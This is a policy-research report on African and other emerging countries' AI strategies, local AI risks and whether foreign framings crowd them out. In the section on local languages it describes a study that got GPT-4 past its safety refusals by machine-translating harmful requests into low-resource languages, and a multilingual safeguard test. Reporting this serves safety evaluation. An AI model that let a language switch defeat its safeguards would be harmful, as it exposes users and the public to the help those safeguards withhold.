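The most worrying result for policymaking is that biased writing assistants can change their users' opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote about a social issue while an assistant, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested ways to complete their sentences. The participants' own views moved towards that side. Most didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't prevent the shift.

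An official who drafts a section on AI risk with an assistant could be influenced in the same way. However, the researchers biased their assistant on purpose, while an ordinary assistant may be less biased, or biased in different directions from one sentence to the next. Officials also have to argue with superiors, lawyers and other ministries. A committee might correct one person's shift, unless everyone on it uses the same assistant.

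### How much official text comes from a model?

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-written text in a large collection of documents without identifying any particular document. They do this by comparing how often certain words appear in text by people, in text by models and in the collection. For a single word, the estimate is:

share = (rate in the collection − rate in human text) ÷ (rate in AI text − rate in human text)

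Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 12% of AI sentences and 3.4% of the sentences in a collection. The estimated share of AI sentences in the collection is then (3.4 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 14%. Researchers combine many words because a single word might become more common for other reasons.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues, 2025) applied a method of this kind to UN press releases, among other texts, and estimated that models had written or substantially changed about 14% of the text in the press releases by late 2024. That share has probably risen since. The method can't distinguish a paragraph a model wrote from one it heavily polished. Press releases are also routine and written quickly, so the figure for strategies could be quite different.

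Judging a single document is much less reliable. An earlier paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), tested seven detectors on human-written essays for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written. They did far better on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since 2023, but many of the officials who write AI strategies work in their second or third language, so detectors could wrongly flag their writing too.

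Even a good detector makes many false accusations when most documents are innocent. Imagine 100 strategies, of which models wrote 20. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag:

20 × 0.90 = 18 AI-written strategies

80 × 0.10 = 8 human-written strategies

Nearly a third of the 26 flagged strategies would be human work. A detector's flag is therefore enough reason to ask a ministry for its drafts and prompts, but not to discipline anyone. An invented reference is much stronger evidence that a model was used, because people writing without one seldom make up a whole article with a volume and page number.

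### How strong is the evidence for each effect?

| Possible effect | Best evidence | Strength of evidence in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Officials confirmed invented references in South Africa's draft | Strong that it happens; weak on how often |
| Uniform wording | The experiment with Indian and American writers | Moderate for individual writers; weak for national strategies |
| Altered priorities | The experiments with biased assistants | Moderate for individual opinions; very weak for national strategies |

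National strategies already resembled one another before language models were widely available. More than two-thirds of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin counted came out by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Models could have increased the resemblance since then. To measure by how much, researchers would have to compare how similar strategies were before and after 2022 while accounting for everything else that changed, including the UNESCO assessments and the EU AI Act.

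Showing that a language model changed a policy's priorities is even harder. A draft may neglect a local risk because of the model's tendencies, a donor's template or a minister's own views. None of the cases in this section includes the drafts and prompts needed to tell which.

### A test with several models

Researchers could get better evidence by having several models draft a strategy for the same country and comparing the drafts with what people there consider most urgent. South Africa would be a good choice because it has a 2024 framework, written submissions and a withdrawn draft, and will soon have a new one. The models' training data will include coverage of the scandal, however, so the researchers should repeat the test for a country that has never published a strategy.

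1. **Rank the local risks first.** The researchers use surveys, records of incidents and interviews, and fix the ranking before any model writes a word. Submissions to the government help, but they shouldn't decide the order. Those on South Africa's framework came from Microsoft, Huawei and the banking association as well as a children's rights centre.
2. **Vary the brief.** Five models from different companies and countries each get three briefs. The first names only the country, the second adds the local evidence, and the third adds the OECD and UNESCO texts instead. Because a model gives different answers to the same request, each writes 20 drafts per brief, for a total of 300.
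3. **Include human drafters.** Officials or policy students write strategies from the same briefs, some with a model and some without. People borrow too, so a model's draft means little without theirs beside it.
4. **Change the country's name.** The researchers give the models the first brief again with another country in it. If only the place names change in the drafts, the models are filling in a template.
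5. **Score the drafts blind.** Coders who don't know how each draft was produced check its facts and references, measure its similarity to the others, and rank the risks by the actions, money and staff it assigns to them. Counting mentions would be too generous, since a model can easily mention everything.

The coders can then compare each draft's ranking with the local one using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

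ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of risks. Suppose there are five, and a draft based only on the country's name puts the locally ranked risks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in positions 3, 1, 4, 5 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 16:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.2

If the same model has the local evidence and ranks the risks in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation rises to 0.9. These numbers are invented. Five risks are too few to trust the score of a single draft, which is one reason for having so many drafts.

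A pattern like this would mean that the model can follow local priorities but has to be given them. A ministry could fix that by collecting the evidence before using the chatbot. If the score stayed low even with the evidence in the brief, officials would have good reason to use models only for editing and not for deciding priorities. If the people writing without a model scored just as badly, the researchers would have to look for the cause in what everyone had been reading.

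## Which AI risks are most pressing in these countries?

Researchers need a record of local concerns from outside the government's own strategy to judge whether a borrowed template has pushed those concerns aside. For most countries without a frontier lab, that record is patchy. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data exist yet on what people think about AI. The polling company Gallup is surveying people in more than 140 countries on the subject during 2026, in partnership with Microsoft. Smaller surveys, reported incidents, court rulings and research by people in these countries already point to several risks, though their rankings differ.

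### What people worry about

In September 2026, Gallup and the Pew Research Center each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart, with almost opposite headlines. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern, although worry is high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). More adults felt positive than negative in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew's headline was about pessimism over jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

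Both can be right, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect it to put people out of work. Even within one country, the answers depend on the question. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Brazil was among the most positive countries when the British firm Public First asked whether AI would make society better. When Pew asked about AI in daily life, 52% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States.

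That figure comes from a Russian news summary of Pew's results, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), which gives more country detail:

- **Jobs.** In Australia and South Korea, 76% expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Nigeria is the only country where slightly more people expect a gain (27%) than a loss (26%).
- **Inequality.** In every country surveyed, more people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Hope that it will narrow the gap is highest in Pakistan, at 24%.
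- **Daily life.** More people are excited than concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

Inequality is the most widely shared worry in the survey. Concern about jobs is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). But low concern in poorer countries doesn't always mean confidence. Only 10% of Bangladeshis are more excited than concerned, and even fewer are more concerned than excited, so at least four in five gave some other answer. Nearly half of Nigerians predicted neither a gain nor a loss of jobs.

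Many people also fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI systems. When Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies, this was among the most common worries, along with job losses and misuse by criminals or other bad actors. Many respondents described AI "taking control" in some form. The published summary doesn't break these fears down by country, so Americans and Canadians, who were the most pessimistic overall, may account for much of the result. Still, the poll suggests that ordinary people worry about more than immediate harms.

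Surveys can miss harms that people haven't noticed. A street trader turned down by a credit-scoring program may never learn that a program was involved. People in emerging economies are also more likely to consider existing AI safeguards adequate, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, even though many of their regulators have little capacity to enforce rules. Researchers and the public can also disagree. African researchers list the energy and water use of data centres among the continent's AI risks, but Ipsos' *AI Monitor* found that at least two in three people in every market it surveyed think AI's benefits outweigh its harm to the environment. South Africans, Colombians, Indonesians and Thais are among the most worried about environmental collapse, yet they are even more willing than others to accept that harm.

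### Jobs, and the people who train the models

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* explains why automation could hurt some poorer countries more than the survey answers suggest. English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting call centres and other outsourced office work. An industry association puts the number of digital workers in Kenya at almost two million, and outsourcing brings Ghana about $200 million. If companies in rich countries can automate this work, Kenya and Ghana lose an export industry as well as jobs. There is less evidence of actual losses. The paper says a chatbot at the telecoms company MTN has affected call-centre staff numbers, but gives no figure.

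Some outsourced workers help to make AI models. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers for the outsourcing company Sama took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Workers told the magazine that reading the passages had left them mentally scarred. Rules on how companies may use AI in Kenya would not have protected them, because the harm came from helping to make the product.

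Interests differ within a country. A finance ministry that wants foreign contracts has a reason to keep labour cheap and rules light, while a union wants higher pay and psychological care, which might send some of the contracts elsewhere.

Young people's views also vary. Across the countries Pew surveyed, they worry about job losses more often than older people do. But a 2026 survey of young people in eight African countries, India and Nepal found them generally more optimistic about work than their Western peers, three of the researchers write in allAfrica (2026). Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, Stuff reports.

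### Elections and conflict

In a telephone survey in seven African countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, 82% of respondents said they get news from social media at least a few times a week (Afrobarometer, *Africans are increasingly online*, 2026). False election content can therefore reach most of them quickly.

The evidence for the documented cases is weaker than their frequent repetition suggests. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* claims that altered audio and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions in Kenya in 2022, and Iluobe and Selvan repeat the claim. The source given is a BBC article published a month before that year's election, with a headline about misinformation on academic qualifications. The tensions were real, but this is weak evidence that AI worsened them.

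OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation, which had generated articles and comments to influence Ghana's presidential election. The comments appeared on the organisation's own posts, and the report gives no evidence that they changed any votes. OpenAI held the evidence because it could see what the group had typed into ChatGPT, and Ghana's electoral authorities depended on the company to tell them.

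*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* blames deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech for worsening ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war. But the war ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and the paper's stronger evidence concerns older kinds of AI. Facebook's algorithms promoted inflammatory posts, and its moderation systems failed to catch them. Regulating only deepfakes would not address either problem.

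### When a model doesn't know the language

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, such as a system's ability to help with a biological attack, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions put a system to use. Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. A model can pass every test for model risks and still give a nurse dangerous instructions in a language nobody tested. Orembo cites a preliminary report from July 2026 in which the UN's scientific panel on AI described machine translation turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and confusing categories of disease.

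Developers train AI models mostly on text in English and a few other large languages, so the models are more likely to make mistakes in other languages. Participants at a Commonwealth meeting raised this problem because many citizens of member countries don't speak English at home, according to The Commonwealth's *AI governance through a Commonwealth lens* (2025). The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) points out that errors also do more damage where people have little choice but to trust the system.

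Safety training can fail in the same way. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely through English examples, and the refusals may not carry over to other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University used an ordinary translation program to translate harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several languages for each request, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

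In a broader 2025 test, Singapore's AI safety institute and partners from other countries, including Kenya, put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. Language models graded the answers, but their grades did not always match those of human reviewers. A small country that used automated grading to save money would therefore still need to pay fluent speakers to check the results.

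Too much caution can also do harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that in 2020, Meta's moderation system in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time, which presumably means that 77% of the posts it flagged should not have been flagged. A system like that can silence people who are reporting violence while missing real threats.

### Police cameras and foreign suppliers

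Ugandan police said in 2020 that facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists feared that the government would use the same cameras against its opponents. A ministry would learn very little about which group to listen to by surveying Ugandans on whether they support "AI for public safety". Activists in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, have voiced the same fear about new cameras, though this is not evidence that misuse has occurred.

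In 2019, police in Buenos Aires, Argentina, held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after the city's facial recognition system identified him as a wanted robber. The software had recognised him correctly, but the police database contained his details in place of those of another man with the same name. More accurate software would therefore not have prevented his detention, though a working procedure for challenging the match might have. In 2022 a judge ruled that the city's use of the system was unconstitutional because the required oversight was missing.

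Foreign suppliers can also be a surveillance risk. In 2020 Reuters reported on a memo about suspected Chinese hackers stealing camera footage from the African Union's headquarters. Others alleged that the spying was done through cameras supplied by Huawei. China's government denied the allegations. Replacing foreign suppliers would be slow, because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*.

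People in the same country can rank the risk of depending on foreign technology very differently, because domestic control isn't always safer for citizens. In 2022 the Nigerian government sought access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts it considered unacceptable. To a security service, a foreign platform's power to refuse such a request is a loss of sovereignty, but a journalist or a member of a persecuted minority may depend on that refusal.

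### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is the broadest attempt to set priorities from within Africa. Its 25 contributors work mainly at African universities and research centres. The paper is more independent of governments than the strategies are, but it still had some outside influence. Canadian and British aid bodies funded it, and its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects) come from the International AI Safety Report. The contributors added local examples to those categories, such as mobile-money fraud and the electronic waste that ends up in Accra.

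They propose five steps:

1. Base AI safety policy on human rights, starting with the people most exposed to harm.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach the public about AI, from schoolchildren to policymakers.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
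5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a first mandate of at least ten years.

The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI found no evidence of any work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 30 of the 41 African countries it assessed. The University of Cape Town now hosts an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, but the continental institute doesn't exist yet.

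The annual forum would deal with cybercrime and misuse that spread between countries, and negotiate with foreign technology companies on behalf of African users. In a section titled "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control", loss of control mostly means losing control of weapons. The section covers armed groups hijacking military drones, mercenaries using AI without oversight, and terrorists producing propaganda with open models. It doesn't discuss an AI system escaping human control by itself.

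Other African researchers have taken up that question. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI use a similar number of casualties but set the financial threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. Zambia's economy produced roughly $26 billion in 2024, so the two definitions give very different results:

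0.05 × $26 billion = $1.3 billion

$200 billion ÷ $26 billion ≈ 7.7

An AI-caused loss of $1.3 billion in Zambia would be severe under the African definition, but a loss equal to seven years of the country's output would still fall below the companies' financial threshold.

Ireri and colleagues treat risk as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid mistakenly cuts the power (the hazard). A hospital with good generators would be barely affected, but a city whose hospitals have no backup power is vulnerable, and the number of patients on ventilators is its exposure. Developers who test the system in a rich country could measure the hazard accurately and still miss most of the risk.

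They also think AI is no more likely to become misaligned in Africa than elsewhere, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But unfamiliar conditions there may expose faults that every copy of the model has. If so, testing in Africa would help protect people elsewhere, which is a better argument for it than fairness alone.

The definition leaves out slow harms, though, because a severe risk has to materialise quickly enough to overwhelm the people and institutions dealing with it. Orembo's main examples are slow: credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance, or an automated welfare office with no right of appeal. She calls such risks existential for the people affected. A country with a small testing budget would spend it differently depending on which approach it followed.

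African experts also disagree about open models. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* presents wider access to models as a practical way for African researchers to join safety work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* warns that this openness also helps groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab. Experts agree more about how severe the risks are. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect advanced AI to do disproportionate damage on the continent.

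### Is missing out the greatest risk?

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." On this view, the worst outcome is that other countries use AI to cure patients, teach children and raise productivity while Ethiopia doesn't. By contrast, the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu argued in 2025 that Africa shouldn't even be discussing AI while people lack electricity.

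Iluobe and Selvan argue that governments can't wait until they are richer to deal with disinformation, surveillance and job losses, because these harms have already arrived. They partly accept the idea that AI safety is a luxury good, something governments buy once they have met basic needs, since a health ministry short of nurses has good reason to spend its money on nurses. But they argue that the conflict between safety and growth is largely artificial, and that technology companies help create the impression that it exists.

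Safety and usefulness often coincide, but not always. A medical translator that has passed tests in Hausa is both safer and more useful than one that hasn't, but testing takes time, and people whom the tool would have saved may die in the meantime. To weigh that harm against the risk of using an untested tool, a government would need to know how much good the particular system does. Estimates of AI's total value to Africa are too uncertain to help, since they differ by a factor of more than 200. Alia Zafar, a director at the Commonwealth Secretariat, suggests that officials start more narrowly, by asking why their country needs AI and in which industry.

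Missing out on AI's benefits should count as a local risk, because leaders and many young people clearly regard it as one. A country can face this risk alongside the others, for example if its clinics lack useful AI while its police cameras use too much of it.

### Where the evidence runs out

These sources barely cover small island states. Public First's fifteen countries include Singapore but no small island state in the Pacific or the Caribbean. The youth survey, Afrobarometer's seven-country poll and Pew Research Center's 25-country *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) include no small island state at all. A poll in Lagos or Jakarta can't show whether islanders worry most about, for example, losing a small language or depending on a single undersea cable for every AI service.

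Minorities are hard to see even in countries with good surveys. Pew's 2025 survey reached 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States, or about 1,180 per country. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A group that makes up 5% of the population would contribute only 59 people, and the margin rises to:

0.98 ÷ √59 ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points

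The survey could fail to show that one group is far more worried than its neighbours. Māori concerns about data reached New Zealand's officials through Māori organisations and advisers, but few minorities elsewhere have equally strong channels to government.

Data on public opinion is easier to find for wealthier countries without a frontier lab, but the source matters there too. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as Australians' top concerns. It also states that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%.

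The evidence is too uneven to rank these risks for every country, but it is good enough to test a strategy. For each risk, the table gives an example of a commitment that a government might make if it took the risk seriously.

| Risk | Local evidence | A commitment to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses and inequality | Strong as a public worry, weak on losses so far | Money for displaced workers, beyond general AI training |
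| Harm to data workers | A detailed case in Kenya | Pay and health standards in outsourcing contracts |
| Election disinformation | Several cases, none with a measured effect on votes | Rules for platforms and access to their evidence |
| Failures in local languages | Documented errors and tests, in few languages | Tests by fluent speakers before public bodies buy a system |
| State surveillance | A court ruling in Argentina, activists' warnings in Africa | Independent approval and a right to challenge a match |
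| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Clear from computing figures, harder to link to specific harm | Contract terms on data, testing and changing supplier |
| Severe harm or loss of control | Expert analysis and some public concern, no local disaster | Emergency plans and a part in testing frontier models |
| Missing out on AI | Leaders' statements and young people's hopes | Named uses with measured benefits |

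## Do borrowed framings crowd out local risks?

A borrowed framing crowds out a local risk when it takes attention or resources that the risk would otherwise have had. Critics of national AI strategies often find a real gap, see that donors or foreign texts influenced the strategy, and attribute the gap to that influence. These observations alone don't show crowding out, because a government can also neglect a pressing risk without foreign influence.

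### What would count as evidence

For a given country and risk, the claim holds only if three things are true:

1. Evidence from outside the strategy, such as incidents, court rulings or surveys, shows that the risk is pressing there.
2. The strategy omits the risk or plays it down. Projects, money and staff are a better measure of this than mentions.
3. The risk would have had more weight if the drafters had not borrowed the framing.

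Anyone with the documents can check the first two. The third is about the strategy a government would have written without the borrowed framing, so researchers need a stand-in for it. They could use a draft from before a foreign adviser arrived, the record of a public consultation, the strategy of a similar country that worked alone, or whatever the same government wrote about the risk later. All of these can mislead. A similar country always differs in some other way, and people at a consultation may have read the same foreign reports as the officials.

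To show that a borrowed framing crowds out local risks, one also has to show that the framing came from abroad. Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* argues that African governments organise their AI strategies around "development", and that this keeps failing to protect the people the strategies are meant to serve. That may be right, but development is also a domestic goal for African governments. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), for example, matches its priority uses of AI to Vision 2030, the country's own long-term plan. If a goal like this crowds out a risk, the cause is domestic.

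The Global Center on AI Governance argues more broadly that AI itself is the distraction. It says that African governments are adding AI strategies to older digital plans they never completed, and that pushing AI into every sector crowds out other technologies that may already be doing more good. Researchers would need to compare digital budgets before and after each strategy to test this.

### Development everywhere, safety in places

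The fullest comparison of how African governments write about AI risk comes from Iluobe and Selvan. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. They read each text in full and graded it by hand, because the texts were too few and varied too much in type, length and language to analyse by computer.

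Each of the fourteen strategies received grades for its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. All of them scored high on development, and all but Mauritania's were rated at least "substantive" for specificity. Attention to safety varied more, from low to high.

Iluobe and Selvan sorted governments by the posture they took in their speeches and statements. They call Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda "Development Champions", which talk about growth and say little about risk. South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the African Union are "Governance Advocates", and Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda fall in between. All of them except Morocco put high emphasis on development in their statements.

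When governments discuss risk, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. Concentrated power, weakened democracy and the dangers of increasingly capable frontier AI get little attention in either set of documents. Iluobe and Selvan give a practical reason, which is that a privacy violation has a victim and usually falls under an existing law, whereas a minister who worries about losing control of advanced AI has no obvious office to refer the problem to.

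Iluobe and Selvan's phrase "largely absent" is fair for loss of control but too strong for dependence on foreign suppliers. iAfrica reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. South Africa's withdrawn draft also treated it as a threat. Iluobe and Selvan themselves credit Kenya with raising data colonialism and the power of platforms, which seem to count as structural risks under their definition.

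The grades are rough in other ways. The safety grade covers ethics, governance and risk management together, so a strategy could score high without mentioning advanced AI. The paper reports no check of whether a second reader would have given the same grades. The text and the tables are also inconsistent. Ethiopia's strategy gets a medium-high safety grade in the table, but the text groups Ethiopia with the countries that care mostly about adoption. Nigeria is high in the table and intermediate in the text, while South Africa is medium in the table and among the more safety-minded countries in the text. In all three cases the text fits the grade for the country's public statements, so the strategies and the statements may have been mixed up. The introduction also counts twelve countries, but the table has thirteen.

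### The ratings beside the outside helpers

If outside help pushes safety aside, strategies written with more outside help should rate lower on safety. Most of the names in the table below come from the earlier survey of who helped with each strategy. Obia (2025), in *Africa's AI Policy Ambitions Ignore Energy, Climate and Labor Concerns*, adds Senegal to the countries known to have had help. He says at least one of four bodies took part there: the German agency GIZ, Britain's foreign ministry, the European Union and the former American agency USAID.

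| Safety rating of the strategy | Countries | Outside help on record |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco | Nigeria: staff of technology companies and UN bodies. Morocco: unknown |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda: GIZ and others. Ethiopia: the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), on a 2020 draft |
| Medium | South Africa | Unknown |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania | Zambia: TBI, Finland, USAID. Egypt: UNESCO. Senegal: at least one aid body. The rest: unknown |

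Zambia fits the suspicion about outside help, and Nigeria doesn't. Of the eight countries with known helpers, three rate low. Of the five without, three do. That is a slightly better record for the countries with help, but it could easily be chance. There are 1,716 ways to distribute six low ratings among thirteen countries, and in 708 of them the eight countries would get three or fewer:

708 ÷ 1,716 ≈ 0.41

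If outside help made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 41% of the time. Some cases marked "unknown" may also have involved a consultant whom no one has named.

The three countries known to have worked with GIZ all rate medium-high. If GIZ's help made no difference, the chance of all three rating medium-high or better would be about 7%. But anyone who looks for patterns in a table this small will probably find one, and this one would disappear if GIZ turned out to be the agency that helped Senegal.

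The kind of help also matters, and the table can't show it. One of the 24 members of Kenya's working group was a TBI employee, while in Zambia the institute gave the ministry technical assistance. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effect of an adviser from the other differences between Kenya and Zambia.

### Other reasons for thin safety content

Shehu and Onunwa found that only a few African governments have dedicated multi-year AI budgets. Most rely on donors or on general technology funds that officials can easily divert. When money is that short, AI safety can look like a luxury. But a lack of money explains a lack of inspectors better than it explains why policies leave out risks, because a paragraph about risk costs almost nothing to write. The ratings don't follow income either. Egypt is richer per person than Ethiopia or Rwanda but rates lower than both.

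Ethiopia also shows that a poor country can find money for AI when its leaders want to. In July 2025 the government chose to give its AI institute 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), 42% more than the year before. The institute builds tools such as a system for detecting breast cancer, which could be an excellent use of the money.

**Growth politics at home.** A minister who promises jobs can point to a data centre at the next election, but few voters will thank her for preventing a disaster. *Strategy as governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2026) also finds that African AI policies put considerable emphasis on AI's potential to address long-standing social and economic problems. This explanation doesn't depend on foreign advice, and it fits the uniformly high development ratings better than the others do. It doesn't explain as well why Morocco and Zambia differ so much on safety, since both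 governments want growth.

Iluobe and Selvan think technology companies help marginalize safety by influencing which issues governments prioritize, though they take this claim from other research and don't test it. People interviewed for Kenya's strategy complained that big technology companies had disproportionate influence and were monopolizing opportunities that smaller firms needed. The drafters printed the complaint, which suggests that the companies' influence had limits. Nigeria's high rating also suggests this, since its contributors included 22 company employees. But companies may not mind a section on bias or privacy. They have more reason to resist limits on their market power, so a fair test of their influence would grade those subjects separately.

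Foreign governments and donors push for different AI policies. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes the United States and China competing for influence over African AI while development agencies invest heavily in research and digital governance. One government or donor might urge a ministry to adopt AI faster while another urges it to regulate AI.

Perhaps people in these countries want AI's benefits first. When the Government of Kenya asked in an online survey what an AI strategy should prioritise, research and development came first, followed by education and training, then ethical guidelines and regulation. Focus group participants warned that too much regulation would hurt small companies. Most of the survey's respondents came from universities, civil society and business, and they lived in only 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, so they don't represent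 Kenyans in general. But they have an interest in AI, and they put building it ahead of regulating it.

These explanations can all be true at once. A minister who wants growth will welcome a consultant who recommends adoption, and may have hired the consultant for that reason. In that case the borrowed framing results from the minister's priorities, and removing it would change little.

### Pupils and teachers in Ghana's strategy

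Education is the first of eight pillars in Ghana's AI strategy, yet school staff and pupils have a small part in it. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) coded every reference to education in the strategy under six themes, including teachers' roles, assessment, language and the protection of pupils.

They found that the government treats education mainly as a supply of workers. It wants to train more than a million "AI-ready" young people by 2033 and to introduce coding and data science from primary school. It also has detailed plans to include women, disabled people and rural communities in training. What happens in the classroom gets much less thought:

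- **Teachers** are to take courses, but the strategy doesn't set out what they should know about bias, privacy or judging an AI system's answers.
- **Assessment** is missing. Pupils should learn to use AI to be more productive, with no guidance on how they should disclose that use or how teachers should grade the work.
- **Local languages** are a source of training data for AI models. The strategy doesn't explain how AI could help a teacher explain a difficult idea in Twi or Ewe.
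- **Pupils' data** has no specific protection. Parental consent, automated grading and the commercial use of school records don't come up.

Nyaaba and colleagues also noticed that the strategy appears to contain AI-generated images with no disclosure, in a document that calls for transparency.

The evidence of gaps is convincing, but the case for crowding out is incomplete. The evidence that these risks are pressing in Ghana comes mostly from general conditions, such as high-stakes exams, multilingual classrooms and 4G coverage of 41% in rural areas against 88% in cities. It includes no recorded incidents or surveys of parents. The standard is also demanding, with at least five questions under each theme and at least thirty in total. Few national strategies would pass that many questions about schools, and the education ministry could still answer them in a separate policy.

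The study also doesn't test whether borrowing caused the gaps. It cites earlier comparisons of 24 and 50 national strategies that found the same emphasis on producing workers. Ghana's drafters may have picked up the emphasis from other strategies, or every government may simply want skilled workers. A more direct explanation is who took part. The strategy's acknowledgements and list of key stakeholders feature ministries, regulators, universities and companies, while teachers' unions, parents, pupils and the colleges that train teachers barely appear. A committee without teachers could easily overlook exams even if it borrowed nothing from abroad.

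### What Kenya's consultation kept and what it lost

Kenya's AI strategy borrows heavily from abroad but is still one of the more locally grounded in Africa. Its drafters compared other countries' plans, used UNESCO's readiness assessment and had support from Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain. They also asked Kenyans what worried them and summarized the answers in the strategy, so readers can trace whether a concern raised at a meeting led to a project and, if not, where it was dropped.

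Local concerns about data made it into Kenya's plans. Participants in several forums objected to the country's reliance on foreign data centres, and the Government of Kenya lists data colonialism among citizens' concerns. In response, it plans to strengthen the rules on keeping data in the country, regulate access to data about Kenyans, build three data centres suited to AI within five years and give local AI products priority in public purchasing. American cloud companies have more reason to dislike these plans than to dislike almost anything else in the document.

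The strategy only partly reflects public concern about jobs. At the town halls, people called for the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to automation. The strategy includes many training projects and a review of employment law, but no project for a welfare system.

The workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies got the least attention. Obia read fourteen African strategies, including the African Union's, and found that only Kenya's acknowledges these workers' situation, while Ghana's and Rwanda's encourage data labelling without mentioning exploitation. His praise for Kenya is a little generous. The drafters did report that many Kenyans are stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation. But they mention people working for Sama, the outsourcing company at the centre of complaints over pay and trauma, in a table of Kenya's strengths,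 as evidence of a young workforce ready for AI. No project in the strategy deals specifically with these workers' pay or mental health.

Poor working conditions for Kenya's digital workers are the best candidate for a crowded-out risk in any of the African strategies, because they are so well documented. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* cites reported pay of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour for some Kenyan content moderators, against $21 to $27 for similar work in the United States. In one survey it cites, 27% of moderators reported significant mental distress. Global Compact Network Kenya adds that most digital workers count as independent contractors, so they have no minimum wage, paid leave or social insurance.

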